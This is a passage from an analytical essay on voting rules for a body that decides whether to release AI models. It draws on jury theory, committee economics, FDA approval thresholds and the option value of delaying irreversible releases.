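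A group that adopts a veto therefore has to tell its members what question their votes answer. If the rule is strict, the group can ask, "Do you think this model would do more harm than good?" The question "Are you confident that this model is safe enough?" already accounts for the stakes, so it suits a more permissive rule.

Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who want the best result would make some of this adjustment themselves. A firm in a polyarchy sets a higher standard than a bureau in a hierarchy because it knows that nobody will recheck the projects it accepts, and that some of them have already been rejected elsewhere. With fixed standards, the hierarchy does better when the pool of projects is poor, but letting reviewers choose their standards can reverse this ranking. In one such example, where good and bad projects are equally large, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer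 than half of the projects are good. Comparing rules as if reviewers' caution stayed the same can therefore give the wrong answer.

### Members who differ in skill and confidence

Economists have a general solution for groups whose members share an aim but differ in ability. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush posed the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), with the example of a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), they worked out the best special majority from the size of the group, its members' ability and the strength of the case for the status quo. Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the theory in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

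*First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) explains that a group should weight each member's vote by competence and accept a proposal if the total passes a threshold. The starting odds and the harm from each error, accepting a bad proposal or rejecting a good one, determine the threshold. When a member is equally prone to both errors, the weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the member is right. A member who is right 84.1% of the time then has about four times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

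An equal veto for every member works badly when some members are more accurate than others. Suppose that four members are right 84.1% of the time and the fifth 60%. If only the fifth refuses, the odds that the model is good are still 527 to 1. If only one of the four refuses, they are 42 to 1. At an R of 100, the group should go ahead in the first case and stop in the second. A rule that only counts refusals can't do both, because each case has exactly one.

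Ben-Yashar and Danziger find that when several committees each decide by unanimity, and the two errors are equally bad, the committees decide correctly most often if the ablest experts sit together on the smallest ones. Under majority rule with committees of three, putting the best experts together is never the best arrangement. The unanimity result is a reason to keep a body with a veto small and expert, which may conflict with giving every affected party a seat.

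Confidence matters as well as skill. A yes-or-no vote is the same whether a member is 51% or 99% sure. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, consider this a weakness of the whole literature on voting with a common goal. They ask each member to report a probability instead. If the members' information is independent, the group multiplies its initial odds by the likelihood ratio of each member's evidence and compares the result with the stakes ratio. They prove that a vote can always match this method only if each member's probability can take at most two values, which is rarely realistic.

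Suppose four members favour release and one opposes it in each of two decisions. In the first, the four each put the odds at 2 to 1 that the model is good, and the fifth, who has found something alarming, puts them at 1,000 to 1 that it is harmful. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are about 63 to 1 against the model, so the group should block release even if the stakes are equal. In the second, the four each put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour and the fifth puts them at 2 to 1 against, so the combined odds are 50 million to 1 in favour. A veto gives the right result in the first decision and, at any plausible R, the wrong one in the second, while requiring four of five votes for release does the reverse.

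Pooling estimates also lets a group be cautious while blocking fewer good models. At an R of 1,000, the five members of the main example could average their estimates and release only if the average were above 0.69. They would wrongly release 0.008% of harmful models, slightly fewer than under unanimity, and wrongly block 24% of good ones instead of 58%. These figures assume honest reports and independent errors, so they are an upper limit on what a real group could gain. Still, much of a veto's damage seems to come from reducing each member's judgment to a yes or no.

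### An approval threshold set from the stakes

Drug regulators face a decision of the same form, and there is data on the harm from each kind of error. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or reject one that does work. Trials conventionally hold the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that chance should be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighed the harm from both errors.

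They measured the loss from rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death) that combined deaths and years of disability from US health statistics. They measured the loss from approving an ineffective drug by the average severity of harm from medical treatment, which was 0.07 on the same scale. They assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not. They then chose the trial size and approval threshold together to minimise the expected loss to patients, including those in the trial and those waiting for its result. Dividing 0.07 by the severity of the disease gives the equivalent of R.

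| Disease | Severity | Stakes ratio R | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 5.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% significance level is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and too lax for prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the paper, still supports this conclusion, with optimal levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

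The same objection applies to a uniform veto over model releases. A group that requires unanimity for every model applies one threshold to cases whose stakes may differ by much more than those of prostate and pancreatic cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find the disease for which the conventional test would be right. It would have a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04 and affect some 15,000 to 25,000 Americans. A proposed veto can be examined in the same way. Letting any one of five independent members block a release, starting from even odds, implies an R between 149 and 4,190. Supporters of the veto should be willing to defend a number in that range or explain which assumptions they reject.

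The best trials in the study are also large. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group and a 98% chance of detecting an effective drug, compared with 1,345 patients in each group and a 90% chance for a conventional trial. More evidence makes it less likely that an ineffective drug is approved or an effective one rejected, whereas a stricter threshold reduces wrong approvals only by increasing wrong rejections.

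Even with such data, regulators have been slow to build the stakes into their thresholds. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior information. The first approach it proposes for designing a trial is still to calibrate it to a chosen rate of false approvals, according to a commentary on a statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026). Accounting for the stakes is harder with AI models than with drugs, because the burden of a disease is recorded, while nobody has comparable figures for the harm from a misused model or the good that a withheld one would have done.

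### When the loss could be a catastrophe of unknown size

For AI, the largest part of R may come from an event that has never happened. In principle, the group still calculates R the same way. It averages the possible losses, weighting each by its probability given that the release is harmful, and divides by the average gain from a good release. Because the formula uses only these averages, uncertainty about the size of the loss is not in itself a reason for more caution.

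In practice, whether one refusal should block a release can depend on a small probability of disaster. This could happen if a harmful release usually does about as much harm as a good one does good, but has some chance of causing a disaster a million times as large.

| Chance that a harmful release causes the disaster | Stakes ratio R | Best rule for five independent members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | Four of five |
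| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | Unanimity |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | No release |

Reasonable people could hold any of these three views about the chance of disaster, and no test or historical record would settle which is right. Unanimity is the best rule over a range of R whose upper end is always (p/(1 − p))² times its lower end. That ratio is 28 if members are right 84.1% of the time and just over 2 if they are right 60% of the time. Estimates of catastrophic risk can easily differ by more than that. No one can estimate the risk precisely enough to claim confidently that the stakes call for unanimity rather than four votes out of five or a ban.

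An argument for a veto that relies on very large losses can also become an argument for prohibition. If the possible loss has no limit, the average loss may have none either, and R is then larger than any figure in the tables. No number of approvals could then justify a release. Anyone who proposes a vote must therefore think R is small enough for the members' approval to outweigh it.

A group that accepts a high R can still make release possible by adding independent judges. At an R of 10,000, unanimous approval from five members is not enough, but unanimous approval from six would be. Eight approvals out of nine would also be enough, so in a group of nine, one refusal should not block release. The extra members add far less if they share the errors of the first five.

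The gain forgone also has a tail, because a withheld model might have helped to develop a vaccine or to repair software that an attacker later exploits. Leaving such possibilities out of the denominator inflates R, just as ignoring a catastrophe deflates it. For a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, the tail of harms is probably heavier than the tail of gains.

Votes may also carry information about how large the loss would be. The formula uses the same R whoever refuses and whatever the reason, even though a member who objects over a possible pandemic is claiming a much larger loss than one who objects over spam. The method of reported probabilities could cover this if members also state what harm they expect and how bad it could be. The group could then raise R for the pandemic objection and leave it low for the spam objection, so that a single refusal would block a release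 over a possible pandemic but not over spam.

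## What irreversibility adds

The calculations so far assume that wrongly blocking a good model loses all of its benefits. That is true only if the block is final. A group can usually reconsider a refusal, but it cannot take back published weights. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how to value this difference.

### The value of waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or later, but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner in either case might replace the uncertain future benefits with their average and go ahead if the total is positive. This ignores the chance to decide later with better information. Henry proved that planners who reason this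 way take irreversible steps too often, even if they have no aversion to risk.

The missing item is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version. If not going ahead is worth zero, and going ahead next year is worth an uncertain amount B, then

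quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E means the average over the possibilities. In the first term the group learns B and then chooses. In the second it chooses on the average alone. The first term is never smaller, because a group that learns B can always ignore it.

### A release in two periods

Suppose a group has studied a model and thinks it is 98% likely to be good. A good model produces 1 unit of benefit in its first year after release and 9 over all later years. A harmful one causes 20 units of damage in its first year and 180 over all later years. Holding the model back for a year would reveal which kind it is. The table gives the totals for 100 such models, of which 98 are good and two are harmful.

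| Decision | Good models | Harmful models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | +980 | −400 | +580 |
| Hold for a year, learn nothing, release | +882 | −360 | +522 |
| Hold for a year, learn the truth, release the good ones | +882 | 0 | +882 |

Releasing the models now is worth 580 more than never releasing them, but holding them for a year and then choosing which to release is worth 882. Releasing them all after a year would be worth 522, so the quasi-option value is 882 − 522 = 360, which is the later damage avoided by withholding the two harmful models. Waiting gives up a net benefit of 58 in the first year, so the group gains 302 overall.

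Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that those last two figures are different. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net gain from waiting can be. They quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. If only one model in 1,000 were harmful, the group in the example should release at once.

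### The effect on the stakes ratio

In the example, wrongly releasing a harmful model loses 200. Wrongly blocking a good model loses 10 if the block is final, which makes the stakes ratio R 20. If the block lasts only a year, it loses 1, and R is 200. This tenfold rise depends on the group being able to correct a wrong block but not a wrong release. In the table below, a reversible mistake is one that the group discovers and corrects after a year. The last column gives the best rule for five independent members who start from even odds.

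| What the group can reverse | Loss from wrongful release | Loss from wrongful block | R | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 10 | 20 | Four of five |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 20 | Four of five |
| Only the block | 200 | 1 | 200 | Unanimity |
| Only the release | 20 | 10 | 2 | Majority |

With four approvals and one refusal, the odds are 149 to 1, which is enough to release when R is 20 but not when R is 200. The lone refusal should therefore delay the release for a year but not block it permanently. Irreversibility gives a reason to let one member overrule four, which the curse alone did not.

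If the members' errors have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the group should already require unanimity at an R of 20. At an R of 200, it should hold the model for the year even if all five members approve.

Members may already partly allow for irreversibility when they vote. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more later take a less irreversible position today. If members vote this way, raising the threshold as well would count the same caution twice.

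### When waiting is worth less

The figure of 200 is based on the assumptions that a year's hold reveals the truth, ends on time, loses only one year's benefit and keeps the model out of circulation, any of which could be wrong.

Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn. In the example, a hold that reveals nothing reduces the value of release from 580 to 522. With a partly reliable review that catches 90% of harmful models and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, holding is worth 758, which is still better than releasing at once. But R is then about 96, so the best rule is again four of five.

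Some information may also be unavailable until after release. Fisher and Hanemann separate learning that happens independently of a project from learning that requires it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. AI release involves both kinds of learning. Before release, a developer can retrain its own model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats this test as necessary. The developer will find it harder to learn in advance how thousands of strangers will adapt and combine the model.

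Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning for a technology that can be scaled up but not down. Scaling and waiting both produce information, but scaling risks locking in something dangerous and waiting delays the gains. They recommend a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning, or how far the firm's interests favour taking risks. In June 2026, they also judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature. In their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

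This weakens the case for a hold in which nobody uses the model at all, but it doesn't follow that the group should publish. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the conclusion depends on how much development is needed to get the information, and a few exploratory wells may be enough. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that a limited pilot lets a company learn about its own use of AI while keeping the later choice open. For a model, the equivalent would be hosted access for a limited set of users.

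A hold can also give people time to prepare for misuse, whether or not anyone learns more about the model. How much this would help is unclear, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI harms work.

A temporary block can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is an option only if there is a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision still to make. In the example, if a quarter of wrongful holds become permanent, R drops from 200 to about 62. Even one in 25 brings R below 149, the point at which unanimity stops being the best rule for independent members. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends heavily on whether the group actually revisits the question.

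A halt to research can be lifted. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. The scientists had tied the halt to a discussion, which a right of veto alone doesn't do.

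Delay can also do lasting harm. If a model would have helped to stop an epidemic this year, releasing it next year doesn't bring back the people who died. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delaying a beneficial action often loses significant value, and that the opportunity may be gone by the time the group is ready to act. If a one-year hold lost 4 of the model's 10 units of benefit instead of 1, R in the example would be 50.

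A further drawback of pausing scaling is that existing models stay in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) asks when a developer should insert a fixed period of safety research on the way to stronger models. Early research protects more of the path, but its findings may lose value as the models change. Later research may be more productive because stronger models assist with it, but the world lacks its protection until then. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results keep their value, the developer should do the research before scaling further. Otherwise, the best time to pause may not be the first time somebody wants to block.

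Finally, a rival may release a comparable model during the hold. If there is an even chance of this at the end of the year, R in the example falls to 110, and if it is certain, R returns to 20. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) makes the same objection about preparation. In one of his examples, defenders take two years on average to put a model to use, while sophisticated attackers find a substitute in three months. The defenders then have only an 11% chance of being ready first within a one-year window, and a longer window barely raises it.

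### Asking again

If a group can revisit a refusal, a developer can keep proposing the same release, and a harmful model has to pass only once. This is the unilateralist's curse with repeated votes in place of separate actors. If each vote wrongly passes the model with probability p, and errors are independent across votes, the chance that at least one of m votes passes it is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

The table takes the five members of the main example. The harmful model is worth −1 and the good one +1.

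| Rule | Harmful model passes a single vote | Harmful model passes at least one of twelve votes | Good model still blocked after three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3.1% | 31.5% | 0.003% |
| Four of five | 0.28% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 0.12% | 19.4% |

A developer who can propose a harmful model every month for a year has almost a one in three chance of getting it past a majority. Requiring four approvals out of five lowers that chance to 3.3%, about the same as under majority rule with a single vote. Repeated proposals are therefore a reason to set a higher threshold. If voters' errors are independent from one vote to the next, repeated proposals also make unanimity much less of an obstacle to good models. A good model then passes after 2.4 votes on average and has a 0.14% chance of still being blocked after twelve.

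Fresh errors are unlikely, though, because whatever misled the members in January will probably mislead them in February. If no member's error changes from vote to vote, twelve votes give the same result as one.

Suppose instead that members reconsider the question from scratch on one resubmission in ten, on average, and otherwise repeat their previous votes. The chance that a harmful model gets past a majority within twelve votes then falls from 31.5% to 6.4%, so most of the danger from repeated proposals disappears. But the chance that a good model is still blocked under unanimity after twelve votes rises from 0.14% to 36%. One mistakenly pessimistic member can refuse each time for the same reason, so a hold that should have delayed the model's benefits by a month delays them by a year or more.

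A group can also reduce the risk from repeated proposals by counting its earlier votes. If three of five independent members refuse a model the first time and three approve it the second time, there are five judgments on each side and the odds are back to even. Under a majority rule that counts only the latest vote, the group would release the model anyway. It seems reasonable to ask for new evidence both from a developer who proposes the same release again and from a member who vetoes it again.

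### How far each step can be undone

Publishing the weights is only the last of several steps, and a developer can take back the earlier ones more fully.

| Step | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Stop running the model or delete it | Work the model has already done, or theft of the weights |
| Limited access for vetted users | Withdraw access or change the safeguards | Results that users have kept |
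| Public hosted access | Withdraw access from everyone | Harm done before withdrawal, or rival models trained on its outputs |
| Open weights | Publish warnings and better versions | Every copy already downloaded |

Limited access belongs on the second row only if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Letting approved users download them is closer to open weights, since any one user can leak a copy.

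Even internal use is not fully reversible, and outsiders may not know about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. It calls for ways to inform outside authorities of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. A veto that applies only at publication would come too late to prevent harm that occurs inside the company.

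In the two-period example, a developer that offers hosted access and discovers after a year that the model is harmful can limit the damage to 20, so R is 20, compared with 200 for open weights. The same five members could therefore reasonably require four approvals for hosted access and all five for publishing the weights. Withholding the weights also deprives users of less when they have hosted access, because they already get some of the model's benefits. They would still lack the advantages of openness that Tse and colleagues list, such as running the model on private data and studying its internal workings.

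Limited access can give defenders a new model first, so that they can prepare while attackers are still a generation behind. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest between an attacker and a defender who both use AI. When both get each new model at the same time, as in a full release, moving from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off.

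Hosted access keeps the developer's safeguards in place, so what a group learns from it doesn't fully apply to open weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open release by the most a well-resourced user could get out of the model after retraining it. A year of hosted use without an incident is some evidence that the weights are safe to publish, but much weaker than it looks.

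The Chinese developer Z.ai went through these steps with its model GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the model's score on one test of exploiting such flaws had risen from 24.4 to 54.4 since the previous version. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the company published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai staff helped write that account, so it is not independent. The weights were available for download on 28 August. Two weeks is enough time to run tests, but not to learn much from how people use a model. Withholding the weights was a real option only if Z.ai would have continued to do so after a bad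 result.

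## How members vote when one refusal is enough

The calculations so far assume that members vote according to what they find, but an asymmetric veto may give them reasons not to. A member who wants what is best for everyone may distrust a worrying test result because all the others approve, and a member with other aims may refuse a good release to get something in return.

### Approving against one's own finding

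Suppose five members, each right 84.1% of the time, vote without talking first. One member's tests suggest that the model is harmful, and the odds that it is are 5.3 to 1 on that evidence alone. But under unanimity this member's vote matters only if the other four approve, since otherwise someone else blocks the release. If those four vote honestly, their approvals and the one bad result together put the odds at 149 to 1 that the model is good. The member should then approve unless the stakes are very unequal.

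But every member with a bad result can reason this way, and if they all approve anyway, their approvals carry no information. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) works out where this reasoning leads for juries that must be unanimous to convict. The jurors in its model all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and each has a private clue that may be wrong. If conviction stands for release, convicting an innocent person corresponds to a wrongful release and acquitting a guilty one to a wrongful block.

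They looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting from which no member gains by departing alone. In the one they found, members with good results always approve and members with bad results approve with some probability s. If each result is right with probability p, a member approves a good model with probability A = p + (1 − p)s and a harmful one with probability B = (1 − p) + ps. Members with bad results will approve only some of the time if approving and refusing are equally attractive, which requires

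((1 − p)/p) × (A/B)^(n − 1) = R

The left side is the odds that the model is good, starting from even odds and given one bad result and n − 1 approvals. When both errors are equally serious, so that R is 1, each of the five members in the example approves 54% of the time when their own result is bad. The probability that all five approve a harmful model is then B^5, or 8.5%, compared with 0.01% when they vote honestly.

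| Members | Approves despite a bad result | Wrongful release, unanimity | Wrongful block, unanimity | Either error, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 5.7% | 31.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 54% | 8.5% | 31.7% | 3.1% |
| 11 | 78% | 10.8% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 12.8% | 32.1% | 0% |

With five or more members, unanimity now does worse than a majority on both errors, including wrongful release, which it is supposed to prevent. Adding members makes a wrongful release more likely because each member relies more heavily on the others. When R is 1, the chance of a wrongful release approaches ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1)) as the group grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the chance of either error approaches zero as the group grows under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity.

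How much this weakens the case for a veto depends on the stakes. In the group of five, a member who has a bad result and expects the others to vote honestly will refuse if R is above 149, the point at which unanimity becomes the best rule. So if R is 200, as in the example where only the block is reversible, everybody votes honestly and the error rates are the ones given earlier. If R is 20, members with bad results approve 13% of the time. The chance of a wrongful release rises from 0.01% to 0.14%, which is still low, and a good model is blocked 52% of the time. If the members' errors have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, a member with a bad result has reason to refuse once R passes about 6, because four approvals are much weaker evidence when errors are correlated.

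A group therefore can't use a veto to make its members more cautious than they think the stakes justify. Members who consider the rule too strict will partly undo it with their votes, even though they all want the same thing. If the rule is too strict, this is better for the group than honest voting, but a better rule would help much more.

### What people did in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six. Each group had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held the reverse. Each member privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, so each clue was right 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote for one of the two answers, the equivalent of conviction. Some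 groups also held a non-binding straw poll before they voted.

Under unanimity without a straw poll, members in equilibrium would vote to convict against their own clue 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual rates were a little over a third in groups of three and nearly half in groups of six. People did vote strategically, and more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

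The theory predicted group decisions poorly. In equilibrium, groups of six that must be unanimous would convict an innocent defendant 18.6% of the time, compared with 7% if four votes were enough and everyone voted honestly. Instead, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. Small departures from the equilibrium can account for much of the difference, because a conviction needs all six votes. If members whose clues point to innocence vote to convict 50% of the time instead of 65%, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls from 18.6% to 7.5%, but the chance of acquitting a guilty one rises from 48% to 62%.

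Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken refusal decides the outcome. So a real veto would probably be more protective than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium suggests, partly because people sometimes refuse by mistake, but those mistakes would also block good models.

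### Objecting without blocking

Under unanimity, a member can't express a mild doubt, because any refusal blocks the proposal. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared unanimity with a rule that lets members consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. Any member can still block it, but a member whose result is only weakly bad can dissent instead, and four approvals outweigh that dissent.

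When good and bad clues were equally informative, groups that had this separate veto did as well as groups using majority rule and made about a third as many mistakes as groups using unanimity. Nearly all of the improvement over unanimity came from rejecting fewer good proposals. Bouton and colleagues also ran a version in which a single bad clue was enough to show that the proposal was bad. In that version, unanimity and the separate veto did about equally well, and both did far better than majority rule, under which a member who knew that the proposal was bad could not stop it alone.

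In their second case, honest voting is an equilibrium when approval must be unanimous and one member's bad result outweighs good results from all the others. The AI reviewers described earlier who rarely raise a false alarm but often miss a danger meet this condition, so they have no reason to approve a model against their own findings.

A weakness of the separate veto is that members could all treat every objection as a veto, and no single member could then improve the outcome by behaving differently. Bouton and colleagues found that labels affected whether this happened. When they tested the same rule with the options renamed yes, abstain and no, where "no" blocked the proposal, the results changed significantly. An AI group that wants members to use the veto sparingly would do well to make ordinary dissent the obvious way to say no.

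### Talking before the vote

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model never speak to each other, but real jurors do, and the members of a body deciding on a release probably would too. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds a straw poll before the vote. If members agree about how much evidence they need, each can report their result honestly, see the totals and vote for whatever the combined evidence supports. Nobody gains by lying, because they would all want the same decision once they had seen the same evidence.

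The table applies this to the five members of the main example.

| R | Unanimity without talk: wrongful release / block | Unanimity after an honest straw poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% / 31.7% | 3.1% / 3.1% |
| 20 | 0.14% / 52.4% | 0.28% / 18.1% |
| 200 | 0.01% / 57.8% | 0.01% / 57.8% |

The last column matches what the best voting rule would achieve for each value of R. If the straw poll comes out four to one for release and R is 20, the fifth member sees that the evidence favours release and approves too. Members who share an aim, agree on the stakes and talk honestly would reach the same decisions under majority rule, so a veto does no damage and adds no protection.

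Coughlan obtained a similar result without letting jurors confer, by allowing for mistrials. If a jury must also be unanimous to acquit, a split jury leads to a new trial. A juror's vote can then matter when all the others vote to acquit as well as when they all vote to convict, so a juror whose vote matters can no longer infer that everyone else thinks the defendant guilty. Coughlan found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity does better than any other rule. In the equivalent rule for AI, a single refusal would send the model to a new review, and only a unanimous vote would reject it for good. But a retrial brings in new jurors, and a second review by the same members would repeat many of their errors.

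### When members disagree about how much evidence is enough

Honest talk is harder to sustain when some members are more cautious than others. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) gives an example with three jurors that is easy to apply to a model release. Each member has one test result. A cautious member wants to release the model only if all three results are good, and a permissive member wants to release it if at least one is. No member knows for certain how cautious the others are.

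Under unanimity, a permissive member with a bad result will report a good one. The report can change the outcome only if the other two results are good and at least one of the other members is cautious. In that case the permissive member wants a release and can get it by claiming that its own result was good too. The lie carries no risk because the member can still veto the release if the other results turn out to be bad.

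Under majority rule the same lie can backfire. If the other two members are both permissive and both have bad results, the false report gives them a reason to release a model that failed all three tests, which the liar doesn't want and can't veto. When each result is right 84.1% of the time, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula implies that both types will report honestly if each member has between about a 32% and a 68% chance of being cautious.

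Austen-Smith and Feddersen then prove a general version of this result for unanimity. Members will reliably reveal everything they know before a vote that requires unanimity only if they never disagree about which evidence justifies a change. If they might disagree, somebody always has a reason to conceal a bad result. The proof assumes that some body of evidence would persuade everyone and that everyone agrees which way each piece of evidence points. Whenever full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other threshold, but the reverse is not true. They conclude that unanimity is "uniquely bad" at encouraging members to share what they know.

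This is the most serious of the voting results for an AI veto. A veto is attractive partly because it protects the most cautious member. But that member relies on other laboratories' findings, and the veto gives those laboratories a reason to withhold any that would lead it to refuse.

In this theory, having every member declare in advance how much risk they will accept makes honest debate harder to achieve. Coughlan found that no voting rule can guarantee full honesty if members are known to have different standards. Austen-Smith and Feddersen note that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate therefore conflicts with getting them to share information. Under majority rule, lying is risky because members are uncertain about one another.

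How much people actually lie in such groups is less clear. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* shows that when voters' interests partly conflict, honest communication is never an equilibrium in a large enough electorate, whatever the voting rule. But *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) describes an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which people with conflicting interests talked before voting and mostly told the truth, even where the theory predicted they would not. In that experiment and in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' straw polls, communicating before the vote removed most of the difference between unanimity and majority rule. However, the stakes in a laboratory are small, and a company with a finished model has much more to gain from staying silent about a test.

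These results also apply only when members' claims can't be checked. If members had to prove any result they reported, a permissive member could not pass off a bad result as a good one, and a cautious member could treat any missing result as bad. Unanimity would then have an advantage over other rules, because a cautious member with a veto has no need to hide a good result, whereas one who can be outvoted might hide it to stop the others from approving.

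For AI, it is easier to prove that a test found a danger than that it found nothing. A laboratory that gets a model to produce a working attack can show the attack to the other members, but one that reports finding nothing may have left out something it found. The other members could check such a report if the laboratory showed them the complete record of its tests or let them repeat the tests. A veto would be much safer with these checks than with self-reports alone.

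### Blame for the way one votes

Members can also care about how their own vote looks. A drug adviser may fear blame for approving a medicine that turns out to have severe side effects, even if the evidence justified approving it. Breitmoser and Valasek studied groups in which each member gains when the group decides correctly but also gets a small personal payoff for voting a particular way.

If members get a personal payoff for voting to refuse, majority rule encourages free-riding. A member can tell the others that the evidence supports approval, then collect the payoff by voting to refuse while they approve the proposal. This doesn't work under unanimity because the refusal would block the proposal. In the experiment, between 20% and 26% of people followed a free-riding strategy under majority rule and essentially nobody did under unanimity. Under unanimity, members were also more truthful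 and took more notice of what the others reported, and their groups made better decisions. Breitmoser and Valasek believe this was the first experiment in which unanimity did strictly better than majority rule.

The result supports a veto where approving a release is the uncomfortable choice. Refusing may often be harder, because a member is under pressure from a government, an industry or its own investors to approve. Since one refusal is enough to block a harmful release, each member would then like another member to refuse.

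Suppose all the members know a model is harmful, and each would lose a tenth as much by refusing as from the release. In the equilibrium where they all refuse with the same probability, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.1^(n/(n − 1)). That is 1% for two members, 5.6% for five and close to 10% for a large group. A secret ballot would remove most of the personal loss from refusing, but nobody could then ask the member who refused for evidence.

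### The costs of being overruled and of reaching agreement

Members of an international group are unlikely to share the same aim, and a release may benefit some of them and harm others. The vote then has to settle a conflict of interest as well as a question of fact.

The standard treatment is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider a person choosing a decision rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The best rule minimizes the sum of two things: the harm the person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes, and the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Requiring more approvals reduces the expected harm, which reaches zero under unanimity, but increases the time and effort, most steeply near unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock saw no general reason why the best rule should be a simple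 majority, and expected people to want a stricter rule for decisions that could hurt them badly.

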